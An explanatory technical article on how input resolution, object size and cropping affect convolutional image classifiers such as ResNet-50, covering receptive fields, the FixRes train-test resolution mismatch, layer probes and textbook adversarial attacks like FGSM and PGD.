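# How input resolution and object size affect convolutional image classifiers and their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations

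## How a convolutional classifier reads an image, and what it means to change scale

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "hen", "barbell" or "palace". One widely used type is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which is a stack of layers. Most of these layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the previous layer's output. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard edition has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

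A convolutional neural network (CNN) may give a photograph a different label, or the same label with a different probability, after someone resizes it or crops it more tightly. An attacker can also change the label by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the number of pixels in the image affects how slight the alteration can be. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments on these effects between 2017 and 2023. In that literature, "scale" refers to several operations that change an image in quite different ways. To tell these operations apart, readers need to know how a CNN gets from pixels to a label.

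### From pixels to a label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that many later experiments use. Its standard input is a 224 × 224 colour image with three values per pixel, so the input dimension is 150,528.

The first layer has 64 kernels, each 7 × 7 pixels. At each position, a kernel multiplies the pixel values under it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The kernel moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the output is a grid, called a feature map, of 112 × 112 positions with 64 values at each. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, again with a stride of 2, which leaves 56 × 56 positions. Four groups of convolutional layers follow. The first keeps the grid at 56 × 56, and each of the other three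 halves its width and height, to 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side. The last feature map has 2,048 values at each of its 7 × 7 positions, and one step across it corresponds to 32 pixels of the input.

Global average pooling then averages the 49 vectors into a single vector of 2,048 values. For each class, a final layer multiplies this vector by 2,048 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the class's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns the 1,000 logits z into probabilities:

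p(c) = exp(z(c)) / sum over all classes j of exp(z(j))

Confidence is the probability this step produces, usually for the top class. It depends only on the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable.

### What one position depends on

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the region of the input that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a rule for calculating its width by working backwards from the last layer. If r neighbouring positions in a layer's output matter, then s·r + (k − s) positions in its input matter, where k is the kernel width and s the stride. In ResNet-50, for example, one position after the first pooling step depends on 3 positions across before it, and those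 3 depend, through the first convolution, on 2·3 + (7 − 2) = 11 pixels across. For the whole network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so each of the 49 final positions can in principle depend on every pixel.

In practice, pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the output much more than those near the edge, because they reach it through many more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in many cases this influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian bell curve. In a ResNet for labelling the parts of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but they found that the pixels with a non-negligible effect filled a region about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. That network is not ResNet-50 and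 its task is different, so the figure of 150 does not carry over exactly. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of medical image reconstruction, still relies on the general finding to interpret its results. Each of the 49 vectors therefore mainly describes what lies near its own position, with some influence from further away.

### Why an object's share of the frame matters

Averaging and weighting are both linear operations, so their order does not matter. One can weight the values at each position first and average afterwards. Write f(k, p) for value k at position p of the last feature map, w(c, k) for the weight that links value k to class c, and b(c) for the class's constant. Then

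z(c) = b(c) + average over positions p of m(c, p), where m(c, p) = sum over k of w(c, k)·f(k, p)

The local score m(c, p) measures how strongly position p counts for class c. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues derived this identity in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) and called the grid of local scores a class activation map. They used a sum instead of the average above and set the constant to zero. For a given map size, the sum and the average differ only by a fixed factor. A larger input gives more positions, and averaging keeps the logit from growing just because there are more of them.

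Suppose now that an object covers a fraction a of the positions, that the local score for its class averages u on the object and v everywhere else. The logit is then

z(c) = b(c) + a·u + (1 − a)·v

If the background is neutral (v near zero), the object contributes a·u to its class's logit, which is proportional to its share of the frame. For example, if the local score u is 60 (an invented value), an object covering 4 of the 49 positions adds 4.9 to the logit, and one covering 16 adds 19.6. Because softmax confidence depends on the differences between logits, this is one reason to expect confidence to rise with an object's size.

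This account assumes that high local scores sit on the object, which Zhou and colleagues tested. They modified several networks to make the last map finer (14 × 14 for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier), kept the region where the local score exceeded 20% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On ImageNet's localisation test, where a network must get both the class and the box right within five guesses, the modified GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of the images, or on 37.1% with a hand-tuned way of choosing boxes. AlexNet, an older network trained on human-drawn boxes, failed on 34.2%. The modified GoogLeNet was trained without any boxes, so its local scores clearly carry information about where things are. The scores are also imprecise, though some of the failures are wrong classes rather than wrong boxes.

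The proportionality is only rough, for two reasons. First, receptive fields overlap, so the background affects the scores on the object and the object affects the scores around it. Second, u changes with the object's apparent size, which is the number of pixels across it in the image that the network receives.

### Shifted objects and enlarged objects

A convolution applies the same kernel everywhere. If an object moves, the response to it moves along and otherwise stays the same:

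convolve(shift(image)) = shift(convolve(image))

This property is called translation equivariance. In a network with strides, it holds exactly only for certain shifts (multiples of 32 pixels for the last feature map of ResNet-50), and the image borders disturb it somewhat. Global average pooling then discards position, so an object on the left adds about as much to the logit for its class as the same object on the right.

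The equation fails when the image is enlarged instead of shifted. Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Just a Matter of Scale?*, illustrate this with a kernel whose weights match a small plus sign. The kernel responds to the plus sign wherever it appears in the image. When the plus sign doubles in size, the kernel covers only a fragment of it and gives no response. The network needs a second kernel to recognise both sizes.

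Objects vary in size in photographs because their distance from the camera varies, as *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) points out. An ordinary CNN has no built-in mechanism for handling this variation and can only learn tolerance to size from its training pictures. To provide some variety, Kaiming He and colleagues resized each picture so that its shorter side had a random length between 256 and 480 pixels, then cut out a 224-pixel training square. The same object could therefore appear at sizes that differed by a factor of almost two.

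Altstidl and colleagues tested how far such learning extends to sizes not seen in training. Their benchmark contains emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and aerial objects, each at every size from 17 to 64 pixels in a 64-pixel image. In three of their four scenarios, they trained networks on one third of the sizes and tested them on the rest. They compared a plain CNN with eight designs that had a special mechanism for handling size. Several of the eight did better than the plain CNN, but none kept its accuracy when the training and test sizes were far apart. The networks and images were small, so the results are weak evidence of how wide a range of sizes a large ImageNet classifier can tolerate. They do suggest that the range is limited, and that specialized architectures had not removed the limit by 2022.

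### Three ways to change scale

An experimenter can "change the scale" of a picture in at least three ways. ResNet-50 allows all of them because global average pooling produces a vector of the same length whatever the size of the last feature map.

| Operation | Input resolution | Apparent object size | Share of the frame | Surroundings | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing the whole picture | changes | changes by the same factor | unchanged | kept | lost in shrinking; enlarging restores none |
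| Zooming in: cropping, then enlarging to the same input resolution | unchanged | rises | rises | partly discarded | at most what the original file holds |
| Shrinking the picture, then enlarging it back | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | kept | lost |

An object 64 pixels wide and high in a 224-pixel image covers about 2 × 2 of the 7 × 7 positions in the last map, or 8%, because each position corresponds to 32 pixels. Resizing the whole image to 448 pixels makes the object 128 pixels across. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) report in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that the last map of ResNet-50 grows to 14 × 14 at this resolution. The object then covers 4 × 4 positions, which is still 8%. The averaging formula alone therefore predicts no change in the logit. Any change must come from the local scores, that is, from how the kernels respond to a larger version of the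 same object. Touvron and colleagues studied this resizing because standard ImageNet preprocessing makes objects appear at different sizes in training and in testing.

Zooming in enlarges the object and also removes some of its surroundings. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) zoom in by resizing the picture until its shorter side has a chosen length and then cutting out a square of 224 × 224 pixels. With a length of 448, the object from the example is again 128 pixels across, but now it covers 4 × 4 of only 7 × 7 positions, or 33% of the frame, and most of its surroundings are gone. With a length below 224, the picture no longer fills the square, so they pad the margin with zeros, which amounts to zooming out. An improvement after zooming in therefore has at least three possible causes: a more familiar apparent size, a larger share of the frame, or the absence of distracting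 objects. Comparing the result with that for the whole picture resized to 448 pixels, where the object has the same apparent size but a smaller share of the frame, can help to separate these causes.

The third operation changes only the amount of detail. Shrinking the 224-pixel image to 56 pixels and enlarging it again reduces roughly every 4 × 4 block of pixels to one value, while the object still occupies 2 × 2 positions. In practice, the first operation can also change the amount of detail. A 448-pixel version made from a large original photograph contains detail that the 224-pixel version lacks, whereas one made by enlarging the 224-pixel version has four times as many pixels but no new information.

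### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes in order to make the classifier give a wrong answer. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong class, a targeted attack at one particular class. Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure. Let δ be the list of changes to the d values of the input, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Three measures are common:

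- l-infinity is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- l2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- MSE, the mean squared error, is the sum of the squared changes divided by d.

The choice of measure matters when input resolution varies. If an attack moves every value up or down by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, l-infinity is about 0.004 and MSE about 0.000015 at any resolution. But l2 is the square root of d, divided by 255, so it doubles from 1.5 for a 224-pixel image to 3.0 for a 448-pixel one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) compares attacks on images from 64 to 400 pixels wide and reports MSE, so its figures do not grow merely because larger images have more pixels to change.

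Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest standard attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker needs the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For each input value, the gradient gives the direction in which a change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by the same amount ε in that direction:

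perturbed image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

An FGSM perturbation has an l-infinity size of ε by construction. In one demonstration on an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's answer. On preprocessed 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

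Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as its one-step case. The search usually begins at a random point within the permitted range. At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction given by the gradient's sign, and projects the result back into the range. For l-infinity, this projection means limiting the change in each value to at most ε. For l2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shortens δ to the permitted length if it has become too long. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes both versions.

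Such a search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they experimented only on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong run may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately. If an attack takes too few steps, the network looks more robust than it is. The smallest successful perturbation an attack finds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one that exists.

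## Training at one resolution and testing at another

In 2019 Touvron and colleagues calculated how much an object's size differs between training and testing under standard ImageNet preprocessing, measured how this mismatch affects accuracy, and proposed a remedy called FixRes. They found that a ResNet-50 classifies most accurately when the test images are larger than the training images.

### How cropping changes an object's size

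For training, the software picks a new random rectangle in the photograph each time and resizes it to a fixed square, usually 224 × 224 pixels. The rectangle may cover from about 8% of the photograph's area to all of it. For testing, the software resizes the whole photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224 square, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Training therefore zooms in by a random amount, while testing mostly just resizes the photograph and trims a narrow margin.

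To compare the two, take a square picture with sides of H pixels and an object r pixels across. Let σ² be the share of the picture's area that the training crop covers, so that the crop's side is σ·H. (The random rectangle is usually not quite square, and the calculation ignores this.) Let K_train be the side of the training square, and K_test_image the length to which the shorter side is resized for testing. Then

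apparent size in training = r · K_train / (σ · H)

apparent size in testing = r · K_test_image / H

testing size / training size = σ · K_test_image / K_train

The ratio of an object's width in testing to its width in training doesn't depend on the size of the original picture. With the usual settings, K_test_image / K_train is 256/224, or 1.14. If a training crop covers a quarter of the picture, σ is 0.5 and the object is 57% as wide in testing as in that crop. σ ranges from 0.28 to 1, so the width ratio ranges from 0.32 to 1.14.

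The average takes one more step. The software draws the area share σ² uniformly, not σ itself, and the mean of the square root of a uniformly distributed number gives

mean of σ = (2/3) · (1³ − 0.28³) / (1² − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71

Multiplying this by 1.14 gives 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues report as about 0.80. On average, an object appears about a fifth narrower in testing than in training. It appears larger in training whenever σ is below 0.875, as it is in roughly three out of four crops.

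Cropping more tightly at test time would make the sizes match, but it would show less of the picture and may cut off part of the object. Touvron and colleagues instead enlarge the resized picture and its central crop by the same factor. This matches the number of pixels across an object, but the object often still fills a smaller share of the frame than it did in the training crops.

### Accuracy at other test resolutions

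Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at several resolutions and tested each network at several others, without further adjustment. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which the network's top prediction was correct.

| Test resolution | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
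| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

Every network does best above its own training resolution. The standard network, trained at 224 pixels, gains 1.4 points of accuracy when the test images are enlarged to 288 pixels, and its accuracy declines slowly at higher resolutions. Touvron and colleagues attribute the gain to object size. If objects are on average 0.81 times as wide in testing as in training, enlarging the test images by 1/0.81, to about 277 pixels, should make the average sizes match. Of the resolutions they tested, 288 pixels gave the best accuracy.

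The paper attributes the decline to changes in the output of global average pooling. At 224 pixels, each of the 2,048 pooled values is an average over 49 positions, and only 0.5% of the values are exactly zero. At 64 pixels, each is an average over just four positions, and 29.8% are zero. The fraction above 2 also rises, from 1.2% to 11.9%.

Both changes follow from averaging fewer numbers. The last feature map contains no negative values, so an average is zero only if every position is zero. Suppose each position independently had a 75% chance of being zero (an invented figure). Four positions would then all be zero 32% of the time, and 49 positions almost never. An average of four numbers also varies more from picture to picture than an average of 49. At 448 pixels there are 196 positions, so the pooled values are zero less often and vary less than at 224. The final layer learned its weights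 from the 224-pixel values, so both shifts give it values it was not trained on.

Below 224 pixels, both effects lower accuracy, because objects shrink further from their training size and the pooled values drift. This fits the steep fall to 65.4% at 128 pixels and 29.4% at 64. Between 224 and about 280 pixels, objects get closer to their training size, which raises accuracy, while the drift in pooled values lowers it. Above that range, objects are too large on average, and both effects lower accuracy.

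Accuracy changes less smoothly with test resolution than it appears to in the table. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test resolution one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped at multiples of 32, where the last feature map changes size, with a large drop just after 256. For this reason, they used only multiples of 32 in their main experiments.

### Retraining the last layers

FixRes continues training only the network's final layer and last batch normalisation, using images prepared in the same way as the test images. Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its typical mean and spread. The extra training runs for 60 passes over the data but takes little compute because the software computes weight changes for these last layers only.

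Retraining the end of the ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels raises its best accuracy from 78.4% to 79.0% and moves its best test resolution from 288 to 384 pixels. Training at 128 pixels and retraining the end of the network at 224 takes 124 hours on one graphics processor and gives 77.1%, while training at 224 throughout takes 134 hours and gives 77.0% at the same test resolution. This method saves more time at high resolution. Training at 224 and retraining at 384 takes 152 hours and reaches 79.0%, while training at 384 throughout takes 349 hours and gives 78.2% at the same test resolution.

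The paper's headline result, 79.8% after training at 224 pixels, came from a ResNet-50 that was also trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. CutMix alone had given 78.4%, so FixRes added about 1.4 points. A much larger network, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, improved from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320, which Touvron and colleagues believed to be the highest published ImageNet accuracy for a single crop.

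Most of the benefit comes from retraining the final layer, which alone gives 78.9% accuracy at 384 pixels. Retraining the batch normalisation as well raises this to 79.0%, but a difference of 0.1 points is too small to rely on. Touvron and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, but they calculated it by leaving out a tenth of the validation images at a time, so it does not include the variation between training runs.

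They also tried to correct the pooled values directly, and the results cast some doubt on their explanation of the decline. In one attempt, they fitted curves to the distributions of pooled values at the training and test resolutions, then rescaled the values so that the curves matched. Accuracy stayed at 78.4% at 288 pixels and fell from 76.6% to 76.5% at 448. In another, they matched the mean and spread of each feature separately before pooling. This lowered accuracy to 77.7% at 288 pixels, and from 77.7% to 76.8% at 384. The pooled values do drift, but correcting them in these ways does not restore accuracy. Retraining the final layer does help, perhaps because, unlike either correction, it can also adjust to changes in which features occur together.

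Retraining does not recover much accuracy at low resolution either. When the network trained at 224 pixels is tested at 64, retraining raises its accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%. A ResNet-50 trained at 64 pixels from the start reaches 63.2% on the same images, so they contain enough detail for at least that accuracy. The gap of more than 20 points must come mainly from the earlier convolutional layers, which never learned to recognise objects this small and which FixRes does not change.

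### Object size or extra detail?

The software makes the 288-pixel test image from the original photograph, so some of the gain could come from extra detail rather than object size.

To help separate the two causes, Touvron and colleagues replaced the random rectangles with random crops of a fixed size, which removes the size mismatch. The network trained at 224 pixels then gained only 0.6 points from larger test images, going from 74.6% to 75.2% at 256 pixels. For networks trained at 64 pixels, doubling the test resolution to 128 raised accuracy from 63.2% to 68.2% after training with random rectangles, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.2% after training with fixed-size crops. The extra detail was the same in both cases, so the cropping method must account for the difference.

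However, the control changes two things at once. Random rectangles make objects larger on average, and they also show each object at many sizes, which should make the network more tolerant of changes in size. Without the rectangles, the 224-pixel network loses 2.4 points of accuracy at the training resolution. Dropping them would remove the mismatch but reduce accuracy by more than the mismatch does.

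Object size alone cannot explain the best test resolution either. If it did, the best test resolution would always be about 1.24 times the training resolution, because the calculated ratio is the same at every training resolution. In the table it is 2 times for training at 64 pixels, 1.75 times for 128, 1.29 for 224 and 1.17 for 384. The tested resolutions are widely spaced, but the ratio clearly falls as training resolution rises. Extra detail would explain this trend, because a 64-pixel picture lacks far more of the original's detail than a 384-pixel one and so has more to gain from a higher test resolution.

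Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found further evidence for the role of detail. They tested a range of CNNs at eight resolutions from 64 to 768 pixels, with and without FixRes. One of their test sets, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and other damage, already cropped to 224 pixels. Enlarging these pictures makes objects bigger but adds no detail. For most networks enlargement did not help, as it should have if only object size mattered. The best test resolution was often the training resolution, and FixRes rarely changed that. However, enlargement also makes the noise coarser and spreads the blur, so the test does not isolate the effect of detail.

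FixRes improved most of these networks only marginally on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The improvements were often substantial on two harder sets of photographs: ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that ResNets get wrong, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered surroundings. The reported improvements are somewhat optimistic because Djolonga and colleagues picked the best resolution for each test set using the results on that set. They acknowledge that a user facing unfamiliar pictures could not do this.

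### How later training recipes deal with the mismatch

Retraining at a second resolution complicates a training pipeline, so some developers skip that step and simply train on smaller images than they test on. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a recipe that trains ResNet-50 at 176 pixels and tests it at 224. The lower training resolution raised accuracy by 0.16 points and made training 10% faster. PyTorch reports the best of three runs for each step, so 0.16 points is weak evidence by itself, and deeper networks lost 0.1 to 0.2 points. The mismatch remained, as the network was still more accurate on test images above 224 pixels. Training below 176 pixels reduced accuracy, presumably because too much detail disappears.

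The same recipe resizes the test picture to 232 pixels instead of 256 before cutting out the 224-pixel square, which added another 0.22 points. PyTorch attributes this gain to a mismatch similar to the one behind FixRes, but the wider view seems the more likely cause. The central square covers 93% of a square picture after a resize to 232, compared with 77% after a resize to 256. The smaller resize also moves the average object size slightly away from a match. With training at 176 pixels and the usual range of crops, the formula for object size gives a mean size ratio of about 1.03 with a resize to 256 and 0.93 with a resize to 232.

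In *FixRes*, a small example by Paul (2021), noise could easily be mistaken for an effect of resolution. Paul trained a version of ResNet-50 on 3,303 flower photographs and tested it on 367. Training at 128 pixels and then retraining the final layers at 224 gave 75.2% accuracy, against 71.4% for training at 224 throughout. But the first network had already scored 75.5% at 128 pixels before any retraining, and the second had scored 78.2% one epoch before its final result. The 3.8-point gap amounts to 14 photographs. The example shows how to implement the method but provides no real evidence that it works.

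General improvements in training soon raised ResNet-50's accuracy more than matching object sizes had. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, reached 80.4% at 224 pixels with an unmodified network, whereas FixRes had reached 79.0% at 384. The two kinds of improvement can be combined. In a 2020 follow-up note, Touvron and colleagues applied FixRes to EfficientNet, a family of more efficient CNNs. The smallest member reached 79.3%, half a percentage point more than an already strong training recipe had achieved without FixRes.

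The effect also appears with newer training recipes. Morlier, Léonardon and Gripon (2025), in *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems*, trained ResNet-50 with the updated PyTorch recipe at 64, 128, 160 and 176 pixels, and again found that accuracy was highest when the test resolution was above the training resolution. Because they aimed to save computation, they also compared these networks with others that received 224-pixel training crops but shrank the feature map after the first convolution to the size that a smaller image would have produced. Training took a similar amount of computation, and the networks that shrank the feature map were more accurate. The first layer apparently extracts useful information from fine detail that is lost when the image itself is shrunk.

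### Training at several resolutions

Another way to handle the mismatch is to train the network at several resolutions at once. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports that, as a side effect, accuracy rises at the high resolutions and falls at the lowest. The size mismatch may explain this. At a given resolution, test objects are smaller than training objects, and training on lower-resolution copies supplies the missing smaller sizes, except at the lowest resolution, which has no copies below it. In the paper's experiments, reducing the mismatch between training and test crops shrank both the gains and the losses, as this explanation predicts.

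Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026), in *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, studied a harder case, in which each training image exists at only one resolution. This can happen when hospitals or small devices share reduced images to save storage or protect privacy. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, keeping some at full size and shrinking the rest to as small as 4 by 4, and tested it only on full-size images. The shrunken images were fed to the network without being enlarged, so their objects appeared smaller and less detailed than those in the test images. Adding them still improved accuracy, most when full-size images were scarce.

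Frehr and colleagues also derived an estimate of how much a picture's resolution matters for training. They define a picture's influence as the amount by which adding it changes the probability distribution of the trained weights. To a good approximation,

influence at high resolution / influence at low resolution ≈ variance of the loss on the high-resolution version / variance of the loss on the low-resolution version

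The variance here is across networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. A picture adds little to training if all these networks already handle it equally well, and the detail removed by shrinking it matters only as far as the loss is sensitive to that detail. In simulations with small networks, the approximation was accurate to within 3%, but these networks distinguished only two classes, and each picture was reduced to a few numbers.

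Frehr and colleagues combined 224-pixel photographs of skin lesions from one medical centre with 56-pixel photographs from others. The CNN generally improved as they added more of the small images, especially when the first centre contributed few images. A vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, improved with a few small images, but its gains levelled off or reversed with more. When the other centres supplied full-size images instead, that decline largely disappeared with larger sets of images from the first centre, so differences between the centres alone cannot explain it.

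Large general-purpose networks are now trained at mixed resolutions in a separate stage. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabelled images, mostly at 256 pixels. A final stage of 10,000 steps, for which the paper cites Touvron and colleagues, mixes large crops of 512 and 768 pixels with small crops of 112 to 336 pixels. After this stage, accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher and changed little with test resolution. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose at high resolutions and fell slightly at low ones.

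The same paper compares ConvNeXts, which are modern CNNs, trained on labels in the ordinary way with ConvNeXts trained to imitate the large transformer. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the accuracy of the largest label-trained ConvNeXt fell from 89.6% at 256 pixels to 88.1% at 512, while that of its imitation-trained counterpart rose from 88.9% to 89.4%. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, where the first fell from 55.0% to 47.7% and the second rose from 59.3% to 65.2%. Modern convolutional design therefore does not remove the sensitivity to resolution, but with different training, accuracy can rise at the higher resolution instead of falling. The comparison does not isolate which part of the training made the difference, since learning from a much larger network may matter as much as the resolutions used.

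The accuracy of DINOv3 transformers is even steadier when they are given a new final layer for each resolution, much as in FixRes. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports that the medium-sized version scored 83.6% on ImageNet at 256 pixels, 84.1% at 384, 84.2% at 512 and 84.1% at 768. Tripling the resolution changed its accuracy by about half a point. The 2019 ResNet-50, also with its last layers retrained, gained 1.9 points between 224 and 384 pixels, then lost 0.6 by 448.

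## Which layers recognise small and large objects

Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer's output to find where in a network an object's size matters, since the network's overall accuracy does not show this. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probes are trained. The method comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is usually a logistic regression, which works much like the network's final layer. If the probe on layer 9 is more accurate than the probe on layer 8, layer 9 has made the classes easier to separate.

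Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, used probes to study how image size and object size affect what each layer does. To limit the computation, they averaged each feature map down to 4 × 4 positions before training a probe on it. They also measured each layer's saturation, the share of available directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in the layer's output. A conference version, *(Input) Size Matters for CNN Classifiers*, also appeared in 2021.

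### Larger images without extra detail

Richter and colleagues first tested whether input resolution matters when the amount of detail stays the same. They trained four networks on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, using three versions of the images: 224 pixels wide, 32 pixels wide, and shrunk to 32 pixels then enlarged back to 224. They trained and tested each network on the same version, which avoided the train-test mismatch that FixRes corrects.

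With 32-pixel images, the networks reached only 15% to 46% of their accuracy at 224 pixels. Enlarging the images added no information but raised this range to 53% to 72%, with improvements in all eight combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure rose from 28% to 72%.

The probes suggest why. The team trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 pixels and enlarged to 224 and 1,024 pixels. Accuracy was 84.6%, 92.8% and 86.8% respectively. At 32 pixels, probe accuracy rose substantially only through the first two thirds of the network. At 1,024 pixels, it rose little until the second half. The gains were spread most evenly at 224 pixels, the resolution ResNet-18 was designed for. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) had described an earlier run of this experiment and called the low-saturation layers unproductive.

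These differences are probably too large to be noise, though the exact figures are uncertain. Eight training runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reported in an appendix, averaged 83.2%, which is 1.4 points below the 84.6% in the main text.

*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) separates input size from detail in a similar way. The study compares a network's internal representations with activity in the first visual area of the cortex (V1). A network trained by the standard method on 32-pixel images had a similarity score of 0.046 when tested at 32 pixels. The score fell to about 0.015 at every larger size when the enlarged images held only 32 pixels' worth of detail. With full detail, it fell more gradually, to 0.023 at 224 pixels. Input size alone can therefore change measurements of a network's internal representations,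 although enlarged images are also unusually smooth and all the scores are low.

### Object size or input resolution?

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture increases both the input resolution and the apparent object size. To separate the two, Richter and colleagues placed each 32-pixel picture at a random position on a black canvas of 160 × 160 pixels. This raised the input resolution to 160 pixels without enlarging the object, and the picture covered only 4% of the frame.

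With the picture on the canvas, probe accuracy and saturation developed across the layers much as they had for plain 32-pixel images. Enlarging the picture to fill all 160 pixels gave a very different pattern. Apparent object size is the remaining explanation, because the canvas and the enlarged picture have the same input resolution. The share of the frame cannot explain the difference, since the plain and canvas pictures gave similar patterns even though only the plain picture fills the frame. The team obtained consistent results with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and with VGG16, an older network with a simple stack of layers, on handwritten digits.

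The black canvas makes the comparison clean but artificial, because a real background contains edges and textures that the network has to tell apart from the object. CIFAR-10 objects also vary little in size compared with those in ordinary photographs. Richter and colleagues thought their results were unlikely to carry over to tasks where objects are more localised and more varied in size.

### Comparing the receptive field with the object

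Why should a small object leave the later layers with little to do? Richter and colleagues looked to the receptive field, which limits the size of the pattern that one position in a feature map can respond to. For a plain stack of layers, the earlier rule can also run forwards from the input:

r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × (product of earlier strides)

where k is the kernel width and r starts at 1 for a single pixel. (The preprint prints k − 2 instead of k − 1, which contradicts its own statement that the first layer's field equals its kernel width.) The first layers of VGG16 use 3 × 3 kernels with a stride of 1, separated by 2 × 2 pooling steps with a stride of 2:

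| Layer | Kernel width | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Conv2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Conv3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Conv4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Conv5 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Conv6 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| Conv7 | 3 | 4 | 40 |

In VGG16, an object 32 pixels across just fits into the receptive field of Conv6. An object 160 pixels across first fits at Conv12, whose field is 164 pixels. The field of the last convolution, Conv13, is 196 pixels, so no single position in the convolutional layers covers the whole of an object that fills a 224-pixel image.

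Richter and colleagues use the term border layer for the first layer whose input comes from a layer with a receptive field larger than the image. In VGG16 with 32-pixel images, this is Conv8. In VGG-family networks trained on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and barely improved after it. The team then trained a version of VGG19 with gaps between the kernel weights, which widen the receptive field without adding weights or pooling steps. The border layer moved closer to the input, and so did the point where the probes stopped improving. This is better evidence for the role of the receptive field than a comparison of unrelated networks, because little else changed.

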